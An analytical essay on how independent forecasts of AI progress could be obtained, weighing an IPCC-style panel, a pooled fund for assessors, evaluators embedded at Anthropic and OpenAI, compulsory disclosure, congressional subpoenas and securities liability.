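In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for a body modelled on the IPCC to assess what AI systems could do and make evidence-based predictions. One of their questions was where AI models might be in three years. If a panel had answered it that autumn, anyone could now compare its prediction with what happened.

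A fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed a week later. Its seven authors included Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The panel would regularly estimate when AI would reach technological milestones and help to develop benchmarks, but it would have no power to make rules. It would need stable funding that left it free to reach its own conclusions. The proposal left open where that funding would come from, how to govern the panel, and how to persuade enough countries to join.

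Like the IPCC, the panel Suleyman and Schmidt proposed would summarise research instead of doing its own. They thought this would avoid conflicts of interest. But the IPCC can draw on evidence that oil companies didn't produce, since universities and governments run most of the world's weather stations and climate satellites. A panel that only reviewed AI research would have to rely heavily on what developers chose to publish, so the comparison with climate science is weakest here.

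Suleyman and colleagues hoped that developers would share more information with a panel they trusted, and proposed that the panel protect companies' intellectual property to make them comfortable doing so. This arrangement gives companies some influence over the panel, because they might stop sharing information if the panel embarrassed them.

Suleyman and Schmidt's ties to the industry are a reason to read their proposal carefully. They presented the panel as something to set up before "we charge head first into over-regulating", and companies that don't want new rules may welcome a long period of fact-finding. Still, legislators need to understand what they are regulating, even if people with industry ties are the ones saying so.

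Since then, the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report have taken on much of the proposed work, but not the estimates tied to specific dates, which matter most for forecasting.

### Pooled funding

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies follow the example of a group of 19th-century German business owners, but act before a disaster happens. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of Germany's TÜV safety organisations.

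Each leading company might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. If five companies each paid $30 million a year, the fund would receive $150 million a year, about three times the total of the nine grants that Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving.

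The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could punish a critical assessor by hiring another. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company after a set period, and giving them a protected way to report interference.

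The effect on independence would depend on how independent an assessor already is. A small firm that depends on one developer's fees would become more independent, while METR, which accepts no money from AI companies, would gain a new tie.

The plan also gives the industry a large role in setting up the fund. A nonprofit would run it, but the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded, would bring the first members together and provide the first money. If contributions stayed voluntary, companies that disliked the results could all stop paying, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

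Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for safety assessments. It could also pay for forecasts, but money alone wouldn't give forecasters access to a company's records. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that assessors would need enough access, and suggest letting them examine models in secure computing environments that prevent copying.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable evaluator. ETV Bharat reported that Sam Altman also supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. McCandlish described these arrangements as separate from METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress.

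Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun embedding outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

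Delays matter more for forecasts than for most safety findings. If an assessor predicts in January that a company will automate most of its research by July, but the report comes out in June, governments have lost nearly all the time they had to prepare.

Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. But those examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. An AI company can choose its assessors and, at least when an agreement ends, dismiss them. METR also works inside both companies, so its reports on them wouldn't be fully independent of each other.

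Embedded assessors would be very useful to a separate forecasting body. They could collect dated probabilities from a company's own researchers and give them, sealed, to an outsider who would publish them two years later, though neither announcement includes such a scheme. The delay would make the details less useful to competitors, and the public could begin to learn how well people inside the companies forecast.

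### Compulsory disclosure and subpoenas

A company that voluntarily discloses its progress may help rivals that disclose nothing. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI wants a law requiring disclosure of progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also hopes that its early figures will encourage shared standards of measurement.

If the law let each company choose its own measures, a company could report whichever had improved most, or least, depending on the audience. A better law would list and define the measures, and require companies to keep reporting the old ones after adding new ones. Someone, perhaps the embedded assessors, would also have to check the figures.

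OpenAI wants its transparency to leave room to protect security and proprietary information. Some exemption is reasonable, but a broad one would remove much of the benefit, since almost any figure about the pace of research has commercial value. One solution is to give a forecasting body the full figures in confidence and publish only some of them. The forecast could then draw on inside evidence without being written by the company.

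Congress can subpoena documents that a company wants to keep private. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that Congress can compel people to provide evidence it needs to make laws. A committee could use this power to obtain METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, as thezvi suggested, and to question the company's forecasters under oath.

Subpoenas work best when legislators already know that a particular document exists. They are a poor substitute for regular data, because a committee usually needs a majority to issue one, the company may fight it in court, and members may be more interested in embarrassing a chief executive than in how fast AI capabilities are growing. A committee can review confidential information in closed session, but companies would have to trust its members and staff not to leak it.

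### Liability to investors

American securities law already penalises some misleading forecasts. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration filing. A 1995 law protects many forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover statements connected with a company's first public offering. Anthropic said in its November filing that it expected to meet its acceleration threshold. That statement therefore has less protection than the same statement would have in an ordinary filing by Microsoft or Google.

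Liability discourages developers from exaggerating their progress to investors. It does much less to discourage them from understating progress in safety reports, because few shareholders lose money when a company turns out to be more advanced than it said.

It could also make companies say less. If Spindler is right that the risk of lawsuits kept companies from sharing good news directly, developers might respond to tougher rules by withdrawing their dates and probabilities and leaving others to spread the optimism. An outside assessment could spread it unintentionally. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress alarmed people worried about safety, but it may also have appealed to investors, who read it shortly before the company planned to sell them shares.
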